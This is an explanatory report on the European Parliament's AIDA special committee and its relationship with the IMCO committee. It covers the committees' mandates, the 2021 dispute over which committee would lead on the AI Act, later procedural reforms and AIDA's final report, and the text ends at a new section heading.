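# The European Parliament's AIDA special committee and the IMCO committee: from an advisory report to the AI Act

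## What AIDA and IMCO were each allowed to do

The Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA) was a temporary committee of the European Parliament. It studied artificial intelligence (AI) from September 2020 to March 2022 and closed with an advisory report. The Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) is one of Parliament's permanent committees. Together with the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE), it prepared Parliament's position on the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and the EU adopted in 2024. AIDA continued for almost a year after the Act was proposed, but of the two committees only IMCO could change its text, which is the starting point for judging AIDA's influence on the Act.

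### How a draft law passes through Parliament

The Commission, the EU's executive, drafts the laws. The Parliament, whose members (MEPs) are elected by citizens, and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, then amend and adopt them. Parliament does most of its work on a text in committee. According to AALEP's *A Guide to the Work of EP Committees*, Parliament's President sends a Commission proposal to one lead committee and to other committees that may wish to give an opinion on it. The lead committee first discusses the proposal, normally without a text of its own. Its rapporteur, the member in charge of the file, then presents a draft report, members table amendments by a deadline, and the committee votes. An opinion committee follows similar steps and sends its suggested amendments to the lead committee, which can accept or reject them.

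The committees that do this work are standing committees, each with a permanent field. Parliament can also create a special committee to study one subject for a fixed time. Both kinds can write an own-initiative report, which is a report not prompted by a Commission proposal. If the full Parliament (the plenary) adopts the report, it becomes a resolution, which states Parliament's view but is not legally binding.

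### How AIDA came about

In January 2020 an MEP announced that Parliament would have its first special committee on "digital affairs and artificial intelligence", according to Global Data Review's *European Parliament to launch AI and digital affairs committee* (2020). Parliament did not set up the committee until five months later, and gave it a narrower subject.

Klaus Welle, Parliament's secretary-general, and Antonio Tajani, a former President of Parliament, had championed three special committees. The leaders of the three largest political groups divided them among their groups before anyone had settled what the committees would do. The Brussels news agency Agence Europe reported in *MEPs are struggling to agree on creation of special committees* that the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) got first claim on a top post in a cancer committee, the Socialists and Democrats (S&D)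 on one in a disinformation committee, and the liberal group Renew Europe on one in the committee for AI and digital business.

Many MEPs disliked the plan. The Greens/EFA group in particular feared that the new bodies would reduce the powers of the standing committees, and some members of the three big groups agreed. A draft mandate from early February partly addressed this concern. Petitjean and Hansens reported in *Imminent negotiations in European Parliament on creation of special 'artificial intelligence' committee* that the new committee was to stay out of the work of the standing committees already active on AI, including Legal Affairs, Industry and Consumer Protection. It would have no legislative power and could at most adopt an own-initiative report. These limits on AIDA were therefore planned from the beginning, well before there was an AI Act.

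The harder dispute was over whether the mandate should cover digital policy broadly, as Renew wanted, or only AI, as the S&D wanted. Petitjean and Fontana, in *Artificial intelligence paralyses discussions on European Parliament special committees*, attributed the S&D's position partly to work already under way on digital policy, above all on the future Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The groups were already working on own-initiative reports on these matters, and a committee with a broad digital mandate would have interfered with them. The talks were deadlocked in early March.

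On 11 June 2020, the Conference of Presidents, which brings together Parliament's President and the leaders of the political groups, rejected Renew's proposal to extend the AI committee's remit to digital business, according to Agence Europe's *Group chairs reach agreement on special committees*. A week later, the plenary approved the new committee by 574 votes to 41, with 72 abstentions. It was to have 33 members and a 12-month term.

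AIDA's twelve-month term began with its first meeting, on 23 September 2020. Its members elected Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian MEP from Renew, as chair by acclamation, with two vice-chairs from the S&D and two from the EPP. In the European Parliament's *New committee on Artificial Intelligence begins its work*, Tudorache promised that AIDA would "look beyond regulation" and write a medium- and long-term plan for AI in Europe. Axel Voss, a German member of the EPP who also wrote Parliament's report on civil liability for AI, became rapporteur. In March 2021 Parliament announced a six-month extension, to 23 March 2022. Agence Europe's *Extension of special committees* (2021) noted that the extension had met no objections.

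### What AIDA had to do, and what it could not

Parliament gave AIDA three subjects to study, which the European Parliament's *Decision on setting up a special committee on artificial intelligence* sets out:

- how AI will affect the EU economy, with particular attention to jobs and skills, education, health, industry, energy, financial technology, farming, transport, tourism, the environment, defence and online government services;
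- the difficulties of deploying AI, and what AI contributes to business value and economic growth;
- the strategies of countries outside the EU.

From these studies, AIDA had to produce an evaluation, with a roadmap, that defined common medium- and long-term EU objectives and the main steps towards them. It started from four Commission papers from February 2020: a general digital strategy, a data strategy, a White Paper on AI, and a report on safety and liability. In *AI Committee of European Parliament Begins Work*, Marc Rotenberg, director of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, quoted the founding decision's call for a "holistic approach providing a common, long-term position". This was a very wide brief for 33 people with one year to complete it. The brief did not include a draft law, which is unsurprising, since the Commission's proposal was still ten months away.

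AIDA had to submit its evaluation to Parliament's "responsible standing committees". On AI, those plausibly included IMCO, which the February draft had counted among the committees already working on the subject. So Parliament set AIDA up to advise the bodies that would later write the law. The European Parliament's summary of the decision mentions no duty on those committees to respond to the advice or use it.

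AIDA was still sitting when the AI Act proposal came out, but it could not take part in the work on the text by either of the two usual routes. The first is to act as lead committee and vote on amendments to the draft law. Special committees "cannot adopt legislative texts", as the press office explained in the European Parliament's *Parliament sets up special and inquiry committees and a permanent subcommittee*. The second is to send the lead committee an opinion. Rule 207 of the Rules of Procedure, in the version then in force (European Parliament, 2020), barred this: "Special committees shall not have the right to deliver opinions to other committees."

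The rules that the European Parliament (2025) later published suggest the reasoning. Under them, a committee may deliver an opinion if the matter falls substantially within its competence under Annex VI, which sets out the standing committees' fields. A special committee has no such permanent field.

This left AIDA free to investigate. The Swedish-language minutes of its last meeting, the European Parliament's *Protokoll från sammanträdet tisdagen den 22 mars 2022* (2022), record Tudorache looking back on hearings, workshops, missions (visits by delegations of members) and working papers. AIDA could also adopt its own final report and send it to the plenary, which passed it in May 2022. The restriction applied to AIDA as a body, so its members kept whatever rights they held elsewhere. Some, such as the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei, also sat on IMCO.

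### IMCO's powers and its earlier work on AI

IMCO's field covers the free movement of goods (including the harmonisation of technical standards), the digital single market, the economic interests of consumers, and the enforcement of rules in these areas. It excludes financial and postal services, public health and food safety. EU Monitor's *Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO)* lists these areas and exceptions as they stood in January 2021.

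Within that field IMCO can lead on a bill and rewrite it. In May 2023 IMCO and LIBE jointly adopted Parliament's draft negotiating position for the AI Act by 84 votes to 7. Their changes included bans on some forms of biometric surveillance and a special regime for general-purpose AI, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. In March 2026 the two committees backed amendments to the Act by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted*. AIDA had no right to hold such votes and never did.

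IMCO also wrote non-binding texts, and it had begun work on AI before AIDA existed. In its *Motion for a resolution on automated decision-making processes* (De Sutter, 2020), the committee asked the Commission for a "risk-based approach to regulation" and a scheme for assessing the risks of AI. The rest of the motion seems to reflect the committee's experience with products such as toys and machines. The committee called for an update of the EU's product safety laws, because a product that makes its own decisions may change after it reaches the market and behave in unforeseen ways. It also asked for a review of the Product Liability Directive, including the rules on who has to prove what when a product causes harm. It said that consumers who deal with an automated system should learn how it works and how to reach a human with the power to decide, and that doctors, lawyers, accountants and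 bankers should stay responsible for decisions in their professions and be able to overrule the system.

Finextra's *European MEPs demand strong set of consumer rights in AI roll out* reported that the committee approved this text by 39 votes to none, with four abstentions. The plenary adopted it by a show of hands on 12 February 2020, after deleting a reference to data protection, according to Agence Europe's *Parliament validates its position on artificial intelligence* (2020). The Commission published its White Paper on AI one week later.

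IMCO's second text, the European Parliament's *Digital future of Europe* (2021), was much longer. Its rapporteur was Deirdre Clune, an Irish member of the EPP, and Parliament adopted it on 20 May 2021 by 571 votes to 17, with 105 abstentions. The first part covers barriers in the digital single market, and the second covers AI for consumers. The second part calls for a common EU framework for AI that would set the strictest requirements for the highest-risk uses and allow bans on harmful or discriminatory practices. It also calls for a broad definition of AI, a duty to tell consumers when they are interacting with an AI system, and "regulatory sandboxes", controlled settings in which small companies can test products.

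It also asks for a law under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers laws on the internal market. That would place the future AI law in IMCO's field.

Parliament called on the Commission to develop a framework that the Commission had already proposed a month before. The resolution's long list of earlier documents does not include the AI Act proposal, so the resolution can serve as evidence of what IMCO wanted from an AI law, but hardly as a response to that proposal.

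Nine committees, from International Trade to Women's Rights, gave IMCO an opinion on the Clune report. AIDA was not among them because of Rule 207, although it was then eight months into its study of AI.

The two committees still dealt with many of the same subjects. The May 2021 resolution cites the four Commission papers that AIDA started from, and most of the topics in AIDA's mandate appear in some form in IMCO's texts.

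| Subject | AIDA's mandate (June 2020) | IMCO's resolutions (2020 and 2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and liability | Commission report on both as a starting point | Revision of product safety and product liability rules |
| Skills and education | Impact of AI on each | Basic AI training for consumers, reskilling, more specialists |
| Use of AI by business | Difficulties of deployment, contribution to growth | Support and capital for small firms, sandboxes |
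| Transport, tourism, agriculture | Impact of AI on each | Passages on each in the 2021 text |
| Countries outside the EU | Analysis of their strategies | Global standards, a transatlantic AI agreement |
| Defence | Impact of AI | Outside IMCO's field |

This overlap complicates any attempt to trace AIDA's influence. When the AI Act contains an idea that AIDA also recommended, such as sandboxes or a risk-based approach, IMCO may well have held it already, and for some ideas it demonstrably did.

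The two committees sometimes duplicated each other's work. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Commission is abandoning idea of cumulative criteria* (2020) reported that Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, spoke to IMCO on the morning of 27 October 2020 and to AIDA that afternoon. That day she confirmed that the Commission would no longer combine two criteria to decide which AI applications were "high-risk" and would look only at how people use them.

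### The joint meeting of 2 June 2021

Six weeks after the Commission published the AI Act proposal, the two committees heard Vestager together. The announcement carried by IEU Monitoring listed the proposal as the main subject. Anna Cavazzini, the German Green who chaired IMCO, and Tudorache opened the meeting, which members could also attend remotely. Vestager presented the proposal, and Tudorache then chaired a first round of questions from 13 members. A second round of ten questions followed, with speaking time divided by the d'Hondt method, which gives larger political groups more turns.

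The European Parliament's official record, *Pöytäkirja kokouksesta keskiviikkona 2. kesäkuuta 2021* (2021, Finnish version), lists the speakers' names but not their questions. European Interest's *MEPs debate new "AI Act" with EC VP Margrethe Vestager* reported that members insisted on transparency, safety and human oversight, but it does not say which member asked which question.

The two chairs emphasized different things. Cavazzini wanted to keep the single market from fragmenting while protecting citizens, and asked for human oversight and "tough enforcement" against discrimination. Tudorache also spoke of citizens' rights, but added removing unnecessary burdens on companies, supporting start-ups, and cooperating with the United States and other democracies, and called AI "a geopolitical subject". The difference fits the two committees' remits fairly well, though opening remarks by politicians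 from different parties are weak evidence of what their committees thought.

The minutes record one decision, the adoption of the agenda. The meeting was an exchange of views, with no draft report or amendments on the agenda, so it could hardly have decided anything on the AI Act itself. Meeting jointly with IMCO let AIDA's members question the Commission in public about the proposal, but it did not give AIDA a vote on it, and AIDA could not deliver a formal opinion.

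On 6 September, Vestager met members of IMCO, AIDA, LIBE and the Industry committee in the same format, according to Agence Europe's *Targeted online advertising, Margrethe Vestager seeks balance*. By mid-October, Parliament had still not started its internal negotiations on the AI Act. Several committees objected to IMCO leading alone, according to Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2021).

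## The dispute over which committee would lead on the AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and on 8 June Parliament announced that IMCO would lead on it. Four other committees objected, and Parliament took until 1 December to settle how the committees would divide the work. The Commission had proposed a regulation on machinery on the same day as the AI Act, and IMCO led on that too. IMCO's minutes for 1 December, the European Parliament's *Protokol* (2021), show its members discussing amendments to the machinery regulation while still awaiting a decision on the AI Act.

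### What each committee wanted

IMCO's minutes for 25 January 2022 (European Parliament, *Pöytäkirja*, 2022) record that LIBE wanted to lead jointly with IMCO. The Legal Affairs Committee (JURI) and the Industry, Research and Energy Committee (ITRE) each challenged IMCO's lead. The Culture and Education Committee (CULT) asked only to become an associated committee, a status between lead committee and ordinary opinion committee. An associated committee could share competence over certain articles with the lead committee or hold exclusive competence over them, in which case the lead committee had to accept its amendments to those articles without a vote.

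The minutes do not give the committees' reasons, but the proposal and the committees' earlier work suggest them. The Act treated AI systems much like other products, with checks before they reach the market, and rested mainly on Article 114, the internal market provision that IMCO had asked for in its own resolution. That favoured IMCO, but the proposal also restricted police use of facial recognition in public places, for which the Commission relied on Article 16 of the same treaty. That article covers data protection, which is part of LIBE's field.

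The other committees claiming the lead could support their claims with resolutions they had written. AIDA's final report, the European Parliament's *Report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2022), cites these resolutions in its opening pages. JURI wrote the 2020 texts on ethics, civil liability and intellectual property, ITRE wrote a 2019 text on industrial policy for AI and robotics, and CULT wrote a May 2021 text on AI in education and culture. Parliament adopted LIBE's text on AI in criminal law in October 2021, during the dispute.

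Cavazzini, IMCO's chair, asked for IMCO to keep the lead and offered the other committees a role as opinion or associated committees. The chairs concerned met online on 29 September but found no solution, according to IMCO's October minutes (European Parliament, 2021).

### The October compromise and the December decision

The matter then went to the Conference of Committee Chairs, which tries to settle such disputes before they reach the Conference of Presidents. On 8 October it recommended that IMCO share the lead with JURI. LIBE, which had asked to share the lead, would have become an associated committee without exclusive competence over any article. Table.Media reported a week later that the proposal seemed to have revived the dispute.

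On 1 December the Conference of Presidents gave the joint lead to LIBE instead, and JURI became an associated committee.

| Committee | Its request | Recommendation of 8 October | Decision of 1 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMCO | Keep the lead | Joint lead | Joint lead |
| LIBE | Joint lead | Associated, shared competence | Joint lead |
| JURI | Challenged IMCO's lead | Joint lead | Associated, exclusive and shared competence |
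| ITRE | Challenged IMCO's lead | Associated, exclusive and shared competence | Associated, exclusive and shared competence |
| CULT | Associated | Associated, shared competence | Associated, shared competence |

The Conference of Presidents did not routinely depart from the chairs' advice. A week earlier, it had endorsed their recommendations in two other disputes involving IMCO, over machinery and consumer credit, and IMCO kept the sole lead in both.

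Neither the minutes nor the press reports explain why LIBE and JURI changed places. Voss, AIDA's rapporteur, later offered a general explanation in Corinna Visser's article on committee disputes, published in Knigge's *REACH postponed + Turf war in EU Parliament*. He complained that Parliament increasingly assigned laws for political reasons: "Much depends on which party has its eye on which rapporteur." Voss was not neutral, since he sat on JURI and became its rapporteur on the AI Act. Benifei of the S&D and Tudorache of Renew got the two lead posts, while Voss's group, the EPP, got the rapporteur posts in JURI and ITRE. This outcome fits his account, but it fits equally well with the view that a law on police surveillance and fundamental rights belonged partly to LIBE.

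### The division of the text

The settlement reserved parts of the Act for JURI and ITRE. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *Zuständige Parlamentsausschüsse* (2024) lists them with the article numbers of the final Act:

- JURI dealt with the information that developers must give to organisations using their systems (Article 13), human oversight (Article 14), transparency rules for certain AI systems and general-purpose models (Article 50), and voluntary codes of conduct (Article 95).
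- ITRE dealt with accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) and support for small firms and start-ups (Article 62).
- CULT had a share in the rules that decide which systems count as high-risk (Article 6).

Articles 13, 14 and 15 contain some of the main requirements for high-risk systems, so IMCO and LIBE led on the law without full control over its central provisions. The minutes list JURI's status as "Rule 57+". Rule 57 covers associated committees, but the minutes don't explain the plus. Elsewhere in them, "56+" refers to an ordinary opinion with extras such as invitations to the lead committee's meetings, so JURI probably got something similar.

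The environment and transport committees gave ordinary opinions, which brought the number of committees involved to seven. Table.Media reported that ITRE and CULT had also chosen their rapporteurs by mid-December. IMCO and LIBE held their first joint exchange of views on 25 January 2022, nine months after the Commission's proposal. In the European Parliament's announcement of that meeting, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), Benifei stressed safe products, consumers and small firms, while Tudorache emphasised the balance between fundamental rights and competitiveness.

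### AIDA's place in the dispute

AIDA does not appear in the list of claims, the October recommendation or the December decision. Neither IMCO's minutes nor press reports show that anyone proposed a formal role for it. Under the rules, a special committee could neither lead on a draft law nor deliver an opinion, which is enough to explain AIDA's absence.

Parliament expected AIDA's work to influence the legislation informally. When the Commission published the AI Act proposal, IEU Monitoring reported that AIDA was leading a "horizontal debate" that would feed into work on it. In March 2022 Table.Media named the seven committees and added that AIDA's findings would also be incorporated. Neither report described a procedure for this.

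The December decision nevertheless mattered a good deal to AIDA, because AIDA's chair, Tudorache, became co-rapporteur through LIBE. Under the committee chairs' October recommendation, LIBE would have had no co-rapporteur to appoint. AIDA would then not have had what became its most direct personal link to the negotiations, although Voss might have provided another through JURI.

AIDA commented on such disputes in its final report, which it adopted in March 2022. In paragraph 126, the European Parliament asks the EU institutions to handle "internal competence conflicts" better, because these delay laws. The dispute over the AI Act was the obvious recent example, and it had lasted for more than a third of AIDA's 18-month term.

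### The reform of the procedure

The committee chairs were soon working on the same problem. In October 2022 Bernd Lange, a German Social Democrat and by then head of the Conference of Committee Chairs, cited the delay to the AI Act as something that should not happen again, according to Visser's article in Knigge. Under the procedure at that time, an office in Parliament's secretariat proposed a lead committee on the basis of Annex VI. The other committees had four weeks to object. The chairs then negotiated, made a recommendation and passed the matter to the Conference of Presidents.

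Lange thought the procedure was outdated because the committees' fields had not changed since 1999, while more and more laws cut across them. He wanted the committees to settle disputes while translators were still working on a proposal, and he wanted their fields to match the Commission's portfolios more closely. Voss agreed about the delays. Unlike Lange, he also thought the choice of committee affects a law's content, because Green, liberal or left-wing members of the interior committee often see things differently from their party colleagues in the industry committee.

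The Conference of Presidents had already agreed in September 2022 to change the rules and written to the Constitutional Affairs Committee to start the process. That committee's rapporteur, Gabriele Bischoff, presented the European Parliament's *Draft report on amendments to Parliament's Rules of Procedure* (2023) in April 2023. The plenary adopted the changes by 607 votes to 11, with 4 abstentions, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *EP Rules of Procedure*.

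The new rules cut the time for objections to two weeks, according to the European Parliament's summary of Bischoff's report. They also gave the Conference of Presidents six weeks for the last stage, deciding on the chairs' recommendation, according to the summary of the adopted text in the Parliament's *EP Rules of Procedure*. If the Conference missed that deadline, the recommendation counted as approved.

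The 2023 rule could have changed the outcome in 2021. The Conference of Presidents took 54 days to decide on the AI Act, 12 days longer than the six weeks the rule allows. Under the rule, the October recommendation would have taken effect on about 19 November, with JURI as joint lead and LIBE as an associated committee. But the group leaders might have acted sooner if they had faced a deadline.

Parliament revised the rules again in April 2024, by a narrower vote of 429 to 148, with 47 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament adopts its new Rules of Procedure*. *The European Parliament's new Rules of Procedure* (Mańko, 2024) explains the changes, which took effect that July. A committee or political group that objects within the two weeks must now propose an alternative based on Annex VI. The Conference of Presidents can ask the committee chairs for a recommendation,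 and then decides at its next meeting. Two or three committees can lead jointly, with one rapporteur each, and they vote as a single committee.

The reform also abolished associated committees, so Parliament can no longer reserve articles for JURI and ITRE as it did in 2021. As partial compensation, an opinion committee can put its amendments directly to the plenary if the lead committee rejects them.

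Parliament can now set up a temporary legislative committee, as a last resort, when a proposal falls to more than three committees and none has a stronger claim than the others. Its members come mainly from the committees concerned, and it works only on that proposal until the law is adopted. Other committees cannot give opinions on the proposal during that time. The AI Act would have been a plausible candidate, since five committees claimed a substantial role in it. Such a committee would have been temporary, like AIDA, but unlike AIDA it could have amended the law.

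### The dispute of 2025

The new procedure soon faced a test when the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act, on 19 November 2025. Parliament's committees again disagreed about who should lead. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Committees' dispute on AI Act amendments solved by EU Parliament* that by 17 December Parliament had confirmed the original arrangement, with IMCO and LIBE in the lead.

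The committees still fought over AI, but they settled this dispute in about four weeks, compared with more than seven months in 2021. The new deadlines probably helped. The case was also easier because the package amended a law on which IMCO and LIBE had already led together. The committees also had reason to hurry. In Duball's *Irish MEP McNamara tapped AI Omnibus rapporteur*, McNamara, the Irish Renew member who became LIBE's rapporteur, pointed out that rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026.

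By 19 January 2026 IMCO had named its own rapporteur, the Swedish EPP member Arba Kokalari, according to Agence Europe's *EPP and Renew Europe take over task of simplifying AI Act* (2026). The committees voted in March, four months after the proposal, whereas at the same stage in 2021 Parliament had not yet chosen the lead committees.

### The joint working group and AIDA

IMCO and LIBE also created a joint working group to monitor how the EU and its member states apply the AI Act. The Belgian MP Dieter Keuten attended one of its events in April 2026 and described the group in his report for the Belgian parliament (Keuten, 2026, *Échange interparlementaire*). Benifei and McNamara chair the group, which meets every month. Its members come from IMCO and LIBE, including people who negotiated the Act, and from JURI, ITRE and CULT, the other three committees in the 2021 dispute.

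Like AIDA, the group mostly gathers information. It has questioned the Commission's AI Office, data protection authorities, standards bodies, companies and consumer groups. Its subject is much narrower, though, and its findings can be very concrete. At the April meeting on regulatory sandboxes, Benifei said that by March only eight member states had designated an authority as their central contact point, although they had been required to do so since August 2025.

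AIDA had stronger formal standing than the working group because the plenary created it and voted on its final report. Keuten does not mention a comparable right for the working group to submit a report to the plenary. The group also does not decide on legislation. IMCO and LIBE voted on the Omnibus themselves, under the joint procedure named on the title page of the European Parliament's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

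In practice, the group can influence the law more directly than AIDA could, because it belongs to the two committees that amend the AI Act. McNamara also co-chaired it while serving as LIBE's rapporteur on the Omnibus. AIDA's chair gained a similar dual role, but only because the Conference of Presidents had overruled the committee chairs.

In June 2026, 45 MEPs from several groups signed the *Request for the Establishment of a Standing Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which also covers robotics. They argue that such a committee would improve coordination without displacing the work of other committees. One signatory, Maria Grapini, was a vice-chair of IMCO when it began work on the AI Act.

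The letter leaves open whether the new committee would lead on AI laws. If it did, it would have to take that work from IMCO and LIBE. Otherwise, it would have much the same problem as AIDA. The signatories cite bodies in Singapore, Canada and Australia as precedents but do not mention AIDA.

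## How AIDA's final report was written and what it recommended

Almost five years before the MEPs' letter of 2026, Axel Voss had already written that Parliament needed "an ad hoc digital committee with legislative powers". He did so in the first version of AIDA's final report, the European Parliament's *Draft report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2021). Until Parliament had such a committee, he wanted responsibilities clearly divided among the existing ones, and he assigned parts of his programme to them by name. IMCO's share included the regulatory environment for AI, the digital single market and digital infrastructure.

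Voss dated the draft 2 November 2021, when the dispute over the AI Act was still open. The final text includes neither the new committee nor the list of assignments he had proposed. Members instead asked Parliament's "relevant committees" to follow up, without naming any. Paragraph 126, on conflicts of competence, is the part of the final text closest to Voss's proposal.

### From the draft to the two votes

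Parliament limits the length of such drafts, so Voss cut many of his recommendations. He explained in a note that he would table the missing paragraphs as amendments on 6 December. Meanwhile, he put a 55-page version of the draft on his own website.

Members then tabled at least 1,108 amendments. The European Parliament's *Amendments 826* (2021), a batch dated 21 December, ends with that number. If Voss did as he had announced, he tabled some of them himself to add paragraphs missing from his draft, so the total overstates the resistance he met. The text grew from 165 paragraphs to 304.

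AIDA adopted its final report on 22 March 2022 by 25 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. According to Parliament's published roll call, both votes against came from The Left, the most left-wing group. The European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) and the nationalist group Identity and Democracy (ID) abstained. The plenary adopted the report on 3 May by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions, and the groups mostly voted as they had in committee. The plenary column below uses European Parliament vote data.

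| Political group | Committee, 22 March 2022 | Plenary, 3 May 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| EPP | 9 for | 155 for |
| S&D | 6 for | 132 for, 1 abstention |
| Renew Europe | 5 for | 95 for, 1 against |
| Greens/EFA | 3 for | 63 for, 2 abstentions |
| The Left | 2 against | 26 against, 8 abstentions |
| ECR | 3 abstentions | 3 for, 51 abstentions |
| ID | 3 abstentions | 22 for, 2 against, 34 abstentions |
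| Non-attached members | 2 for | 25 for, 5 against, 6 abstentions |

The EU's Official Journal published the resolution under the reference P9_TA(2022)0140, which also heads the Polish edition, the European Parliament's *Sztuczna inteligencja w epoce cyfrowej* (2022). The plenary voted on amendments as well as the whole text, so the resolution's wording and paragraph numbers may differ in places from the committee's report.

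### What Voss's critics changed

The large majorities came after a difficult start. In *EU lawmakers adopt recommendations on Artificial Intelligence*, Bertuzzi (2022) reported that progressive groups had criticised the draft's overall narrative for dwelling too much on an international competition in which the EU was inevitably falling behind. The committee's final text differs from the draft on this and on several related points.

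| Point | Voss's draft, November 2021 | Committee's text, March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| What the digital revolution has set off (paragraph 2 in both) | "a global tech race" | "a global competition" |
| What happens if the EU is slow to act (paragraph 6 in both) | It becomes "a digital colony of China, the US and other states" | It ends up "having to follow rules and standards set by others" |
| Data protection law in health research (25, later 35) | Legal uncertainty from "time and purpose limitations introduced by the GDPR" | A need for "efficient and uniform application of the GDPR" |
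| Use of AI to acquire biometric data (62, later 87) | "can be highly appropriate and beneficial" | "could be both intrusive and damaging or beneficial" |

Voss had economic and political reasons for the alarm. He argued in the draft that Europe's high wages and generous welfare systems depend on its ability to compete globally. He also thought that if Europe did not set AI standards based on its own values, others would set them, which could lead to surveillance and social scoring. Eva Maydell, who spoke for the EPP in AIDA, made a similar point on the day of the committee vote. In the EPP Group's *Artificial Intelligence can increase European productivity by 11 to 37% by 2035* (2022), she warned of "significant threats" if China and Russia got ahead in AI.

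Voss's draft had described digital tools as instruments of manipulation in the hands of authoritarian states, and the committee added "some corporate actors". He had also called the vast majority of AI systems in use almost or completely free of risk, and the committee changed this to "low-risk". Members still concluded that the EU was far from competitive in AI, and they kept Voss's title for the last chapter, "an urgent call for action!".

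The disagreement over the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, was more substantive. AI systems learn from large amounts of data, and the GDPR restricts how much personal data organisations may collect and whether they may reuse it for another purpose. Voss argued that the consent rules hindered further studies with medical data and delayed discoveries. He wrote that autonomous AI systems were "at odds with" some of the law's principles. He also suggested that overly strict data protection could make AI systems more biased by leaving developers with too little training data.

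The committee removed these complaints about the GDPR. In paragraph 153 it asked for uniform implementation of the GDPR across the EU and for data protection authorities with more technical expertise. It treated uneven application as the problem, whereas Voss had also blamed the law itself. Bertuzzi reported that left-to-centre MEPs had insisted on removing Voss's calls to reform the GDPR. The official draft criticises the law but contains no outright call to reform it, so those calls were probably among the recommendations Voss had cut for length.

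Voss's critics did not deny that European developers lacked data. Damian Boeselager, a German Green, welcomed the "strong language" on access to data for researchers, start-ups and small firms, and wanted to stop the concentration of the data economy from spreading to AI. Voss had also warned about the dominance of large technology companies, so the two sides were not far apart on this point, but they were more divided on privacy. In the S&D's statement on the plenary vote, reprinted by IEU Monitoring (2022), Benifei, the group's negotiator on AI, called Europe "a world champion in the protection of privacy" and said that his group would not allow anyone to undermine this.

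### The six case studies

The report examines AI in six fields, which reflect some of the main topics of AIDA's hearings. For each field, the committee set out the opportunities, the risks and the obstacles to wider use.

On health, members noted that AI already outperformed doctors' diagnoses in several instances, but that the law did not make clear enough who was liable for a wrong diagnosis. On the Green Deal, the EU's climate programme, they cited an estimate that AI could cut global greenhouse gas emissions by up to 4% by 2030. But they also noted that data traffic and digital infrastructure used about 7% of the world's electricity at the time, a share that could reach 13% by 2030.

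The chapter on external policy and security covers disinformation, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, which armed forces were already using in conflicts. Under competitiveness, members pointed out that pricing algorithms can collude without communicating as humans do, which makes it hard for competition authorities to prove intent. They found no detectable overall effect of AI on the labour market yet. They condemned covert surveillance of workers, about which Voss had only expressed concern. The chapter on democracy covers how large platforms profile citizens and how voters are targeted with personalised messages.

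The committee found much the same obstacles in all six fields: overlapping laws, a fragmented market, bureaucracy, and too little infrastructure, skill and investment. The next chapter builds on these findings by comparing the EU with the United States and China.

### The figures on Europe's lag

The comparison covers regulation, market position and investment. Members put the United States first overall, with China catching up quickly, and thought the EU was ahead only in its approach to regulation. The main figures in the European Parliament text were these:

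| Measure | Date of figure | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venture capital and private equity funding | 2019 | €2.8 billion | €12.6 billion | €4.9 billion |
| Annual public investment in AI | 2018 for the EU | €1 billion | €5.1 billion | up to €6.8 billion |
| Research and development spending, share of GDP | 2020 | 2.32% | 3.08% | not given |
| People able to connect to a 5G network | not given | 25% | 76% | not given |

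Members also noted that only 7% of EU companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2020, and that 42% of the EU's population lacked basic digital skills. The EU had 7.8 million information and communication technology specialists in 2019, but the Commission expected it to need 20 million. Europe did better in research, producing 26% of high-value publications on AI, but only four of the 30 largest applicants for AI patents were European.

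These numbers support the claim that Europe lagged, though some of them are shaky. The committee put public investment at €1 billion a year, but wrote in the same paragraph that the EU had invested between €7.9 billion and €9 billion in AI in 2019. The larger figure presumably includes private money, but the text does not explain the difference. Voss's draft had put European venture funding at €1.2 billion, less than half the final figure. It had also estimated AI's contribution to the world economy by 2030 at €11 billion, which the committee corrected to €11 trillion.

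The draft included a claim that AI could raise labour productivity by 11 to 37% by 2035, but the final text does not. The EPP Group nevertheless made the claim the headline of its statement on the committee vote and attributed it to Voss's report.

### The roadmap to 2030

The longest chapter is a roadmap "for becoming a global leader". It runs from paragraph 121 to paragraph 293 and has seven parts:

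- Regulatory environment. Parliament asked the Commission to propose digital laws only as regulations, which apply directly in every member state. It wanted strict safeguards for high-risk uses of AI, including "stop buttons" with which a person can halt a system, and strict liability with compulsory insurance when such systems cause harm.
- Digital single market. Member states should rewrite their national AI strategies, several of which were vague, with concrete and measurable actions. Competition law should deal better with collusion between algorithms and the accumulation of data.
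- Digital green infrastructure. All urban areas should have 5G by 2030, and digital infrastructure should be climate neutral by the same year.
- Ecosystem of excellence. The Commission should create an AI skills framework for individuals and set up "AI lighthouses", an alliance of strong research organisations with a common research plan.
- Ecosystem of trust. Consumers should have the right to know whether they are dealing with an AI system. Before hospitals rely on medical AI, developers should test it by a method similar to a clinical trial.
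- Industrial strategy. The EU should adopt a ten-year strategy for the AI industry, with performance indicators and yearly updates, and reduce the paperwork for small firms.
- Security. People affected by police decisions that involve AI should have a means of redress. The EU should press for a binding international ban on fully autonomous weapons.

Some of the recommendations are much easier to check than others. The 5G target has a date and a measurable result, while "AI lighthouses" could mean almost any well-funded research network. The committee admitted in paragraph 120 that the EU could not legislate on everything in the roadmap. Where it could not, the committee recommended political talks with the member states, modelled on the Lisbon agenda, an EU economic reform plan from 2000. It acknowledged the criticism of that plan but credited it with keeping up pressure on governments for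 20 years.

### What kind of technology the members had in mind

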